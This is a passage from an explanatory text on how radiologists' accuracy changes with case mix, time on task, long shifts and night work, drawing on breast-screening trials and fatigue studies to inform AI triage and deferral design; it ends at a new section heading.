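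Accuracy can also change while the reader's decisions stay the same. The radiologist in the example would have given false positives to 4% of the 9,920 healthy women, or about 397. If the AI clears only women whom the radiologist would also have cleared, all 397 are among the 3,924 healthy women who remain. Specificity in that group is 90% because the AI has removed only easy cases. The four cancers that the AI missed may also be faint and hard for people to detect. If so, sensitivity among the cleared women would be below 85% even with no change in the radiologist's criterion.

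A hospital that compared specificity before and after introducing triage could therefore see a fall and wrongly conclude that its radiologists had become less careful. To separate the two causes, it would need to compare readings of the same mammograms under both conditions, as Evans and colleagues did.

The two causes affect a deferral rule differently. The rule already uses the expert's chance of being right on a particular case, so it can allow for harder cases if its records contain enough of them. The effect of prevalence is harder to allow for, because it depends on the other cases the expert sees, and the rule chooses those. If the AI became more confident and cleared 8,000 women, including 12 with cancer, prevalence among the rest would rise again, to 3.4%. The radiologist might become more willing to say yes, and the accuracy figures the designer had used to set the new division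 would be out of date. This kind of change is neither clock-driven nor count-driven, because a radiologist could read the same number of cases in the same number of hours and still have a different criterion if the mix were different.

A service that rechecks the cleared women as a safeguard should judge the recheck by the cancers it finds, because plain accuracy is even less informative for these women than in ordinary screening. The service will need a great many cases to do this, since even a perfect reader would find only one cancer per 1,500 women.

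### AI-supported breast screening

Two very large studies of AI in breast screening divided the work less cleanly than the example does. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. In the trial's final results, published in early 2026, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

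Germany's PRAIM study, published in 2025, followed about 463,000 women in routine screening, where two radiologists continued to read every mammogram. AI software labelled just over half of the examinations as normal, and it displayed a warning if a radiologist cleared an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, although the researchers adjusted for known differences.

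Neither study can isolate a prevalence effect. A person looked at every mammogram in both, so no radiologist read a caseload from which the AI had removed the normal cases. Prevalence across all readings rose in MASAI because women at high risk had two readings and the others had one. For example, if 1,500 of 10,000 women had two readings and those women had 70 of the 80 cancers, 1.3% of readings would involve a cancer instead of 0.8%. But the radiologists could also see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas. A high score means that cancer is more likely in this woman, whatever the rate in the rest of the list, and a mark shows where to look. Both could raise sensitivity without changing how common the reader expects cancer to be.

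A change of criterion alone also explains the MASAI results poorly. If we treat the whole screening process as one reader, the comparison group's d′ is 2.81. At that d′, raising sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% just by saying yes more often would have lowered specificity from 98.5% to about 97.4%. Specificity did not fall, so most of the gain probably came from what the software added. Readers may also have changed their criterion, but nobody can calculate an individual radiologist's criterion from these totals, because they combine the software, one or two readers and their joint decisions about whom to recall.

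An experiment on prevalence would have to hide the AI's scores and marks from the radiologists and change only the mix of cases. A screening service could insert the same mammograms, with known outcomes, into two kinds of list, one with the ordinary mix and one from which software had removed the cases likely to be normal. If radiologists found more of the inserted cancers in the second list and also called back more of the women known to be healthy, their criterion for calling women back would have become more lenient. Evans and colleagues showed that inserting such cases is feasible, though they had to invent patient names and records and keep the results out of the hospital's official reports.

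## A million mammograms in the English screening programme

England's breast screening programme invites women for mammograms every three years, and two qualified readers examine each woman's images. Most readers are radiologists or specially trained radiographers. They receive the images in batches, typically of about 35 women, and both readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If readers find fewer cancers towards the end of a batch, both are more likely to miss cancers in the same women.

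*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes a planned trial of a simple remedy, which is to have the two readers start from opposite ends of the batch. Suppose the share of cancers each reader misses rises steadily from 10% at the start of a batch to 30% at the end. Suppose also that the readers miss cancers independently, and that the programme finds a cancer if either of them does.

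| Woman's place in the batch | Cancers both miss, same order | Cancers both miss, opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 3% |
| Middle | 4% | 4% |
| Last | 9% | 3% |
| Average over the batch | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Reversing one reader's order helps the last women more than it harms the first, so the programme as a whole finds more cancers.

### The trial

Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers went forwards, both went backwards, or one went forwards and the other backwards, in either order. Having both readers go backwards for some batches meant that a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in. Each centre took part for a year, and the final analysis covered 1,194,147 women.

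Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported that screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 fewer cancers per thousand women with opposite orders to 0.4 more. The recall rate was 4.14% with opposite orders and 4.17% with the same order. Readers disagreed about 3.43% of women with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order, although opposite orders should have led to more disagreement if the readers were at their best on different women.

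The trial had some practical weaknesses. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, although the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it. Readers also did not follow the assigned order, or some other part of the procedure, for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group.

A more serious problem is that reversing the order is a weak test of whether readers decline. The researchers designed the trial to detect an increase of half a cancer per thousand women, which they estimated from earlier records at eight centres. In the example above, each reader's sensitivity falls by 20 points, yet reversing the order finds only 0.7% more of the cancers, or about 0.07 extra cancers per thousand women if ten in a thousand have cancer. On the same assumptions, finding an extra half a cancer per thousand would require each reader's sensitivity to fall by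 about 55 points within a single batch.

The gain would be larger if the decline were mainly in cancers that are hard to see. Even so, the trial could easily have missed a decline that mattered to patients. According to the protocol, a trial would need 14 million women to show an increase of 200 cancers detected a year in England, and the disagreement rate would be a more sensitive measure. But in the example, the disagreement rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, also too little for the trial to detect.

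Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also used the trial's records for a more direct test, comparing the first reader's results at different positions in the batch. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The odds of finding a cancer at the 40th case were 0.987 times the odds at the first (95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), so a fall in those odds of more than about 7% over an ordinary batch is unlikely. However, the share of women the first reader wanted to recall dropped from 6.4% to 4.6%.

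### Up to 200 women without a break

A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to develop. But readers often open the next batch as soon as they finish one. In their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time of each decision to join these batches into sessions. A session ended when a reader made no decision for 20 minutes. They followed performance up to the 200th woman, or about two hours of reading at the median speed.

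The analysis covered 360 readers and used only first readers' decisions, because second readers could often see what the first had decided. It left out mammograms examined out of order, since a reader might have put a difficult one aside for later. The researchers used national cancer records to trace cancers that appeared in the three years after screening. Without this follow-up, a woman whose cancer both readers missed would have counted as healthy. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found afterwards.

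Taylor-Phillips and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these records, adjusting for the women's ages and whether they had attended before. The model's estimates below start from the second case because the software could not time the first.

| Case since last break | Recall rate | Mean reading time | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds | 7.1 |
| 40th | 3.99% | 64.0 seconds | 7.0 |
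| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds | 6.8 |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds | 6.4 |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but the fall in cancers found was not statistically significant. Half of the drop in reading time came in the first 20 cases, and nearly half of the drop in recall came in the first 40. This early change looks more like readers settling into the work than becoming fatigued.

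Breaks partly reversed the fall in the recall rate. The rate was about 5% at the start of a working day and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers also counted sessions that followed shorter breaks, the rate started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. Specificity was 95.3% over the first 30 cases of the day and 96.5% after the 90th. Forcing readers to stop every half-hour would therefore probably lead them to recall more healthy women.

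### Differences between women and between readers

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that recall and reading time fell over a batch whether readers went through the list forwards or backwards. The fall in recall is therefore unlikely to be due to women early in the list having more suspicious mammograms, because a reader going backwards would have met those women last and recalled more women as the batch went on. The published comparison stops at the 60th case, so it covers less than a third of the longest sessions.

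Differences between readers could also make the average recall rate fall during a session, even if no individual changed. Suppose fast, confident readers recall few women and work for two hours, while cautious readers recall many and stop after half an hour. Only the first group would reach the 200th case. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a certain length, so that the same sessions contributed at every point up to that length. Recall and reading time still fell, whatever minimum they chose. They did not present the same check for cancer detection.

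Neither check accounts for readers' freedom to stop. A reader who feels tired after 80 cases may take a break, so the sessions that reach 200 are probably those in which the reader felt able to continue. The results might be different if an employer or a triage system made everyone read 200 cases.

### How large a decline is still possible

In the model, the estimated number of cancers found falls by 9% between the second case and the 200th. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). The interval includes 1, so the change is not statistically significant. But the odds ratio covers only five cases, and a small change per five cases can add up to a large one over 200.

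The paper does not give an interval for a whole session, but raising each limit to the 40th power produces one. The odds of finding a cancer after 200 cases could be from about 21% lower to 3% higher. Using the more precise limits in the supplementary tables changes the 21% to 20%.

First readers found about 7.4 of the roughly 10.1 cancers per thousand women revealed by screening and the three-year follow-up, a sensitivity of about 73%. If a session began at that level, a 20% fall would lower sensitivity to 58%, and a 3% rise would raise it to 75%. The study therefore does not rule out a moderate or even a serious decline by the end of a long session.

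The estimate also depends on the minimum length of a break. With a minimum of 10 minutes instead of 20, detection rose slightly over the session, while with a minimum of one hour or more it fell by 2% to 4%. The 20-minute minimum gives the largest fall of the five definitions the researchers tried, which is a reason to treat the 9% with caution. However, the model fits a steady trend in detection, so it could understate a decline that began only after 150 cases.

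### What a stricter criterion would cost

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the falling recall rate mainly to a stricter criterion, and propose that the multiple-decision model of rare targets also applies to time on task. Signal detection theory can predict how much a stricter criterion would lower sensitivity. The next table starts with a first reader with a sensitivity of 73% who recalls 4.66% of women, then keeps d′ at 2.37 and raises the criterion until the reader recalls 3.24%.

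| Per 10,000 women, 101 with cancer | Start of session | 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 466 | 324 |
| Cancers found | 74 | 67 |
| Healthy women recalled | 392 | 257 |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 66% |
| Specificity | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Criterion (c) | 0.57 | 0.76 |

With no loss of ability, the reader would find 9% fewer cancers, the same fall that the researchers' model estimated. The match may be partly luck, given the wide confidence interval, but it means the English data give no reason to think readers became worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The data also do not show that the lower recall rate was harmless.

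The researchers give a reason the loss of sensitivity could be smaller. English readers may recall women so readily at the start of a session that the women they later stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer. In the table, about one in 20 of these women has cancer. If the true proportion were much lower, sensitivity would hardly change.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use the difference between the two recall rates to estimate the benefit as 28,400 fewer unnecessary recalls a year in a programme screening two million women. But if the only change were a stricter criterion, about 1,300 of those 28,400 women would have cancer. A second reader would find some of these cancers, but if software replaced the second reader, the programme would depend on the software to find them.

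Plain accuracy is again higher with the stricter criterion, at 97.1% on the 200th case compared with 95.8% at the start. But the reader misses one more cancer for about every 20 false positives avoided. If a missed cancer is more than 20 times as serious as a false positive, the reader does better at the start.

Because these readers handled every case, the records cannot be used to determine whether the change depends on elapsed time or on the number of cases read. The change partly reverses after breaks, which suggests that the number of cases is not the only influence.

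### The Norwegian records

A Norwegian study appears to contradict the English one. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. They treated a break of at least 15 minutes as the end of a reading session. Norwegian radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Any score of 2 or more sends the case to a meeting that decides on recall, and the study counted any such score as positive.

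Between the 10th and 200th cases, true positives fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings and false positives fell from 5.4% to 3.9%. Sensitivity dropped from 88.6% to 84.8%, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. Backmann and colleagues concluded that the small loss of sensitivity could matter across a whole population.

These percentages imply that d′ barely changed, from 2.83 to 2.80, while the criterion rose from 0.21 to 0.37. The Norwegian radiologists, too, seem to have become less willing to call a case positive, but no less able to recognise cancer. True positives fell by 10%, very close to the English estimate of 9%. Only the Norwegian fall was statistically significant, but Norway had nearly three times as many readings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a stricter criterion reduced cancer detection more in Norway because its readers started from a different criterion,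 but the two estimates are so similar that there may be no difference to explain.

The Norwegian study has two weaknesses that the English one does not have. It counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it overestimated sensitivity by leaving out cancers that both radiologists missed. The order of cases was also less regular. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per thousand readings among the first three cases of a session, but 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues think that radiographers or first readers sometimes alerted colleagues to suspicious mammograms, which those colleagues then read first.

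Leaving out the first three cases, as the researchers did in their main analysis, may not fully solve this. If the most obvious cancers tended to come early, the remaining ones would be fewer and harder to see, and both true positives and sensitivity would fall without any change in the radiologists. The Norwegian study had no reversed lists to check this, so the English study is the better test of cause, even though the Norwegian one gives a more precise estimate.

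Radiologists in Norway also read faster as they went on. Their median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in true positives. If that estimate is right, slowing readers down would recover only a small part of the loss.

### Larger changes in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of radiologists have found much larger and less consistent changes. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six experiments, combining two because their methods were similar. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, compared with about 1% in screening. The table gives the change in percentage points over one session, with an asterisk for statistically significant results.

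| Cases in one session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | +15* | +8* |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 | +7 |
| 60 X-rays for broken bones | −1 | +27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 |

In the shortest session, readers improved on both measures, which a change of criterion cannot explain. They may have been getting used to the experiment. The bone X-ray results resemble the English ones, with fewer false positives and almost no loss of sensitivity.

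The chest CT scans, which readers searched for small lumps in the lungs, are the exception. A criterion strict enough to lower sensitivity by 41 points would usually raise specificity by far more than 3 points, unless false positives were already very rare, so the readers probably missed lumps for some other reason, such as poorer discrimination or lapses of attention. This was also the experiment in which the equipment set the pace, as Mackworth's clock did, by scrolling through the images at a fixed speed.

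Taylor-Phillips and colleagues urge caution about all these figures. They used experiments whose raw data they already had, rather than selecting experiments systematically, and did not correct for the number of statistical tests. Most of the experiments used only a few different case orders, so a run of difficult cases near the end could look like a decline in the reader's performance.

The difference between the CT experiment and the screening records matters for the design of triage systems. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that English readers' control over their pace and breaks may help explain why they showed no vigilance decrement. Software that sent cases at a fixed rate, or set a time limit for each answer, would take that control away, and the 2024 findings would then be a poor guide to how the reader would perform.

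*Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn’t decline over time*, a summary from NIHR, the national research body that helped fund the trial, notes that the findings apply only to programmes with two separate readers, which are rare in the United States. The trial also did not record how long readers had already worked that day, what else they had done or how tired they felt, so its evidence concerns time on task rather than lack of sleep.

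## Radiologists on long and overnight shifts

The English records follow readers for about two hours at a time. A hospital shift lasts eight to twelve hours, and by the end a radiologist may have strained eyes after reading cases all day or, on nights, may also be short of sleep. There is surprisingly little research on this fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a systematic review of fatigue in medical imaging that covered the literature up to January 2017 and found 27 relevant papers, of which fourteen were reviews and only ten were primary studies.

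### Before and after a day's reading

In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues tested 20 qualified radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in the specialty). Each read X-rays from 60 patients, half with a fracture, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. The average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after. This means that, given one patient with a fracture and one without, a reader would rate the wrong one as more suspicious about 12% of the time before work and 15% after.

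Krupinski and colleagues also measured accommodation, the eye's ability to focus at a given distance, and found larger errors after the day's reading. According to HealthExec's *JACR*, a news report on the study, readers had become more short-sighted, and extra false positives and missed fractures each accounted for half of the loss in accuracy. A stricter criterion would have reduced false positives, as it seems to have done in English breast screening, so these readers probably became worse at telling broken bones from intact ones.

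Krupinski and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on eye strain. If they are right, resting the eyes might help even when the reader has slept well. But as Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out, nobody checked whether the readers with the most strain also lost the most accuracy. The loss was also small, and AuntMinnie's *Long shifts may reduce radiologists ability to focus* (2010) quotes the researchers as saying that their sample was "just sufficient" to detect it.

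Later experiments by the same group gave mixed results. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell found that radiologists were also less accurate at detecting small lumps in the lungs after a day's work. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that only the residents' accuracy fell, from 79% to 75%. In a third experiment, 20 radiologists looked for major fractures on CT scans after eight hours of work and did as well as 20 rested readers from earlier studies (scores of 0.945 and 0.944). Major fractures may be too easy to spot for a small decline to show, and the tired and rested readers were different people.

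A fourth experiment, *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search* (2017), examined the tendency to overlook one abnormality on a chest X-ray after finding another. Fatigue reduced true positives more than false positives. False positives had risen in the first bone experiment, so fatigue did not affect readers consistently even within this series of studies.

### After a night shift

Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, found a larger loss. Five qualified radiologists and seven residents each read 20 bone X-rays in two sessions while a camera tracked their eyes. One session was at 4 p.m., near the end of a nine-hour day shift, and the other at 8 a.m., an hour after a nine-hour night shift. Fifteen of the X-rays showed a fracture, and readers could take as long as they liked.

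| Measure | End of day shift | After night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.926 | 0.806 |
| Fractures found | 124 of 180 | 108 of 180 |
| False positives | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Viewing time per case | 24.8 seconds | 35.9 seconds |
| Places the eyes stopped, per case | 65 | 105 |
| Time until eyes reached the fracture | 11.1 seconds | 14.9 seconds |

Calculated from these counts, d′ fell from 1.99 to 1.45, while the criterion barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.47. Readers seem to have become less able to tell whether a fracture was present, rather than more reluctant to report one. However, the estimate depends heavily on three extra false positives. Without them, d′ would have fallen only to 1.75.

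The tired radiologists searched for longer but found less. Radiologists' eyes rested on the fractures they missed for an average of 0.55 seconds after a night shift and 0.69 seconds after a day shift, so they had looked at many of the fractures they didn't report. A rule that made tired radiologists spend longer on each case might not have helped.

This slowing contrasts with breast screening, where readers sped up. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a night shift makes people sleepy, while a long day makes them impatient. They cite a study in which radiologists read the last five bowel scans of the day 29% faster than the first five. Alternatively, the readers may have taken extra care because they knew someone was watching. In a busy hospital, tired readers might have to keep to their usual speed, which Hanna and colleagues expect would lower accuracy further.

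The readers had been at work for a similar time before the afternoon test and the test after the night shift, so the difference in their results is probably due more to lost sleep than to hours worked. They might have done even better than in the afternoon if tested soon after a night's sleep. Eleven of the 12 did worse after the night shift, but the size of the drop varied widely, and 20 X-rays are too few to measure any one person's decline.

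### The last two hours

In many American teaching hospitals, residents write preliminary reports overnight and senior radiologists check them later. Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues (2013), in *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, reviewed 8,062 such reports from 12-hour night shifts at one hospital. They found 79 major discrepancies, meaning corrections that could affect the patient's treatment or outcome. The approximate rates below come from their published percentages.

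| Hours into the shift | Reports | Major discrepancies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 560 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,223 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,798 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6 to 8 | 1,583 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 8 to 10 | 1,610 | 12 | 0.7% |
| 10 to 12 | 1,185 | 23 | 1.9% |

The rate of major discrepancies stayed level for ten hours and then more than doubled. A deferral system that assumed a steady decline in accuracy would underestimate the resident's accuracy in the middle of the night and overestimate it near the end. After adjustment for the type of scan and other factors, the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high in the last two hours (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). The unadjusted ratio was about 2.4, so a harder mix of cases explains part of the increase.

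These shifts began at 7 or 7:30 in the evening, as Health Imaging's *Sleepy docs make for sloppy reports* notes, so the eleventh and twelfth hours always fell in the early morning. Ruutiainen and colleagues could not tell whether the residents erred because they had worked too long or because they were working when they would normally be asleep. Starting the shift at different times would help to separate the two causes.

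The same hospital group then studied shorter shifts. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reported that major discrepancies on CT scans fell from 2.2% to 1.1% after night shifts went from 12 hours to 10. Removing the last two hours from the table above would lower the overall rate by only about a sixth, so either the shorter shift helped residents from the start of the night or something else at the hospital had changed.

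Qualified radiologists also make more errors late at night. Patel and colleagues (2020) studied 10,090 CT scans of the body read by 32 fellows, radiologists in further specialist training. According to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, the fellows made errors in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings, and 69% of them had a higher error rate at night. Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* reports that the rate was 2.5% in the first half of the night and 3.7% in the second, even though the work was less intense than during the day. Sicker patients at night might explain the difference, but weaker readers choosing nights cannot, because the same fellows worked both shifts.

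### Large ratios of small numbers

In the largest datasets, major discrepancies are much rarer. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) quotes rates from a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues. The rate for MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight.

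The first of these overnight increases is 53% in relative terms, or 8 more discrepancies per 10,000 examinations. The second is one more per 10,000, and its statistical significance reflects the size of the dataset more than the danger to patients. Plain accuracy would give a deferral rule almost no basis for treating day and night differently, since a radiologist would be right 99.85% of the time by day and 99.77% by night.

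A serious loss of ability can still produce such small numbers. Suppose that one examination in 100 contains a fracture as hard to see as those in the overnight experiment. Readers in that experiment missed 31% of fractures after a day shift and 40% after a night shift. That 9-point difference would add only 9 misses per 10,000 examinations, because only 100 of them would contain such a fracture.

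Discrepancy rates also leave out errors that nobody notices. A missed tumour is counted only if a second doctor looks at the scan, sees the tumour and reports the mistake. If checkers find half of the errors made by day and half of those made at night, the measured ratio of night to day error rates is correct, but the true difference between the rates is twice the measured difference. If they check night work more carefully, the ratio is wrong too.

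Because errors are rare, it also takes a long time to measure how night shifts affect an individual radiologist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.15% to 0.23%, an analyst would need about 46,000 examinations from each kind of shift. A radiologist who read 50 a shift would need more than 900 day shifts and 900 night shifts to read that many. A hospital can use its discrepancy records to estimate the average effect of night shifts, but not to identify which radiologists cope badly with them.

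### Volume of work

Radiologists usually read more cases on longer shifts. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations from a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans remotely for many hospitals. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that major discrepancies increased with both shift length and volume. According to Aquino and colleagues, errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. This matches the pattern among Ruutiainen's residents. Health Imaging notes that the company's radiologists probably handled more night work and more urgent cases than most radiologists, but in quieter surroundings.

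Some single-hospital studies suggest that volume has a stronger effect. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found that residents had nearly three times the odds of missing something on a high-volume shift, according to Radiology Business. Their odds of error also rose during busy periods within a shift. In neuroradiology, which deals with the brain and spine, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) linked higher shift volume to more errors at a large academic hospital and argued for volume limits.

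An earlier study by Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) found more errors in cases that took longer to read. Complicated cases take longer and are easier to get wrong, so this does not necessarily mean that reading quickly is safe. But it shows why a triage system should not treat a long reading time as a sign of care. The effect of volume can be confounded in a similar way, because busy shifts may also bring more seriously injured patients and more telephone calls. If so, sending the radiologist fewer scans would remove only part of the extra risk.

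Other findings suggest that errors do not simply rise with workload. The number of examinations in a shift had no detectable effect on major discrepancies among Ruutiainen's residents (odds ratio 1.00 per extra examination, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.01). Even at the upper limit of that interval, 25 more examinations would raise the odds by only about 28%. Patel's fellows made more errors at night, although they had less work then.

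York, Jenkins and Ireland (2019), in *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, studied 2,947 ankle X-rays that emergency doctors, rather than radiologists, had read first. Major discrepancies affected 4.1% of X-rays read between midnight and 8 a.m. and 2.7% of those read during the working day, but this difference just missed statistical significance. They suggest that a light workload could cause the higher rate overnight, which would be consistent with the underload account of vigilance, where people make more errors when they have little to do. However, they did not know how long each doctor had been working, so lack of sleep fits their figures equally well.

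### Time of day and day of the week

Accuracy may also vary during ordinary working hours. Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) studied the mammography workshop that Mou and colleagues cite. False positives there rose from about 17% of healthy cases in the early morning to 28% in the late morning.

Lack of sleep is an unlikely explanation. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that performance in laboratory tasks generally improves over the day and declines at night, with some evidence of a dip after lunch. If different readers took the test at different times, those with lower specificity may have taken it later. Volume and time on task could also contribute if readers had already read many cases that morning.

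Changes are much smaller in routine screening. Stinton and colleagues separately analysed the English trial's records, dividing the day into three periods. Readers were 7% more likely to recall a woman when they read her mammogram between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. At a recall rate of about 4%, that is roughly 3 more women per thousand. The researchers found no significant link between time of day and cancers detected.

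Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), a Swiss team, used software to compare the text of residents' preliminary reports with the final versions that senior radiologists had approved. Health Imaging's *Workload fatigue is harming radiology residents’ reporting* puts the total at more than 117,000 reports. The two versions became less alike as the working day and the week went on, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*. Aquino and colleagues add that reports improved after breaks.

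Residents' reports needed more editing later in the day and week, but the findings do not show how many more fractures or tumours the residents missed. A senior radiologist can rewrite a clumsy paragraph without changing its meaning, or reverse a diagnosis by deleting the word "no", so the amount of editing is not a direct measure of diagnostic accuracy. Mou and colleagues nevertheless base simulated experts for a deferral system on these data.

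### Nights without a decline

*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that senior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital did not correct junior radiologists' emergency reports more often at night. The study covered 8,338 reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote during 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts. Senior radiologists corrected 25.1% of the day reports and 21.9% of the night reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. Corrections also became less common in the second half of a shift, falling from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.0% at night.

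Working conditions may have protected these radiologists. The hospital limited shifts to 12 hours and gave staff 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Volume also fell from 30 reports an hour earlier in the night to about 10 after 2 a.m. Wu and colleagues think the slower pace allowed more careful reading, whereas York and colleagues proposed that a slower pace caused errors in Glasgow. But hospitals differ greatly in what counts as slow. By Wu's comparison, even the quietest Shanghai night was more than six times as busy as the nights Patel's fellows worked.

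The Shanghai figures could also reflect fatigue among the senior radiologists who made the corrections. They were working shifts too, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the seniors may have checked less rigorously as they tired. If a junior radiologist makes more mistakes and a tired senior catches a smaller share of them, the correction rate can fall while the number of uncorrected mistakes rises. A correction rate above 20% suggests that the count included some differences of opinion or style, although the researchers tried to exclude these. In their closing summary, Wu and colleagues call the night rate significantly lower "despite higher workloads", but their own results on significance and hourly volume contradict this.

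A Finnish study, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023), avoided the problem of tired checkers. Two experienced radiologists reviewed 1,006 X-rays of injured limbs and joints without seeing the original reports. Errors did not differ significantly between morning, evening and night shifts, or between days of the week.

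A year later, Huhtanen and colleagues explained in *Correction* (2024) that their software had swapped sensitivity and specificity because it treated normal X-rays as the positive cases. Their main conclusion still held. In the corrected figures, sensitivity was 89% during the day and 84% in the evening and at night, while specificity was 92% and 91%. Readers may therefore miss more fractures in the evening and at night, whereas the original tables suggested they might wrongly report more fractures in healthy patients.

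That 5-point difference may be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real decline. If abnormal X-rays were about equally common in both periods, the data fit anything from a 2-point improvement to a 12-point fall in sensitivity. The corrected table also combines all readings from 4 p.m. to 8 a.m., so readings by radiologists in the first hour of an evening shift could hide a decline among those working at 5 a.m.

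### Why day and night are hard to compare

First, the patients are different. Among Ruutiainen's residents, the odds of a major discrepancy were more than five times as high for CT and ultrasound as for ordinary X-rays, a far larger effect than that of the last two hours. A hospital that did more CT scans at night would record more errors even if its radiologists never tired. Difficulty also varies within one type of image. In the Finnish study, 44% of the abnormal findings between 3 and 4 p.m. were subtle, a higher share than at any other hour the researchers listed.

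Staffing also changes outside office hours. In surveys that Aquino and colleagues cite, about 40% of institutions relied on trainees alone to read children's scans for at least part of that time. Comparing their errors with those of daytime specialists would confuse the effects of experience and fatigue. A night radiologist may also have fewer interruptions, which could offset some of the effect of lost sleep.

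Radiologists who choose nights may also tolerate them unusually well. Some hospitals employ teams who work mainly or only at night, often for seven nights followed by two weeks off. In one survey, 67% of those who had left such posts had done so within three years. Those who stay are more likely to have body clocks that suit the work, so their accuracy is a poor guide to a daytime colleague's accuracy on an occasional night.

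Sammer and colleagues found that at a children's radiology service, reports written between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. had the lowest rate of cases that coworkers flagged as worth learning from, even though radiologists on that shift handled the highest hourly volume. The rate was highest between 5 and 10 p.m. Selection might help explain this finding, which Aquino and colleagues also describe. However, coworkers choose which cases to flag, so the low overnight rate could also mean that fewer people looked back at the night's work.

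If night scans are also harder for the AI, a fall in the radiologist's accuracy is no reason to give the AI more night scans. To compare the accuracy of the two, a hospital could record the AI's answer on every scan, day and night, and have specialists later check a random sample without seeing the time or either answer. It would also need to compare each radiologist's night work with their own day work, because a hospital-wide average would mix changes in accuracy with changes in who is on duty.

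## Limits on resident doctors' working hours

Comparisons of day and night work in radiology are hard to interpret because the patients and the doctors on duty differ. Randomised trials can avoid this problem, and American hospitals have run several on residents' working hours. These residents treated patients rather than read scans, but the trials show what can happen when a hospital gives doctors more time to sleep and also changes how many patients each one looks after.

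### How the rules changed

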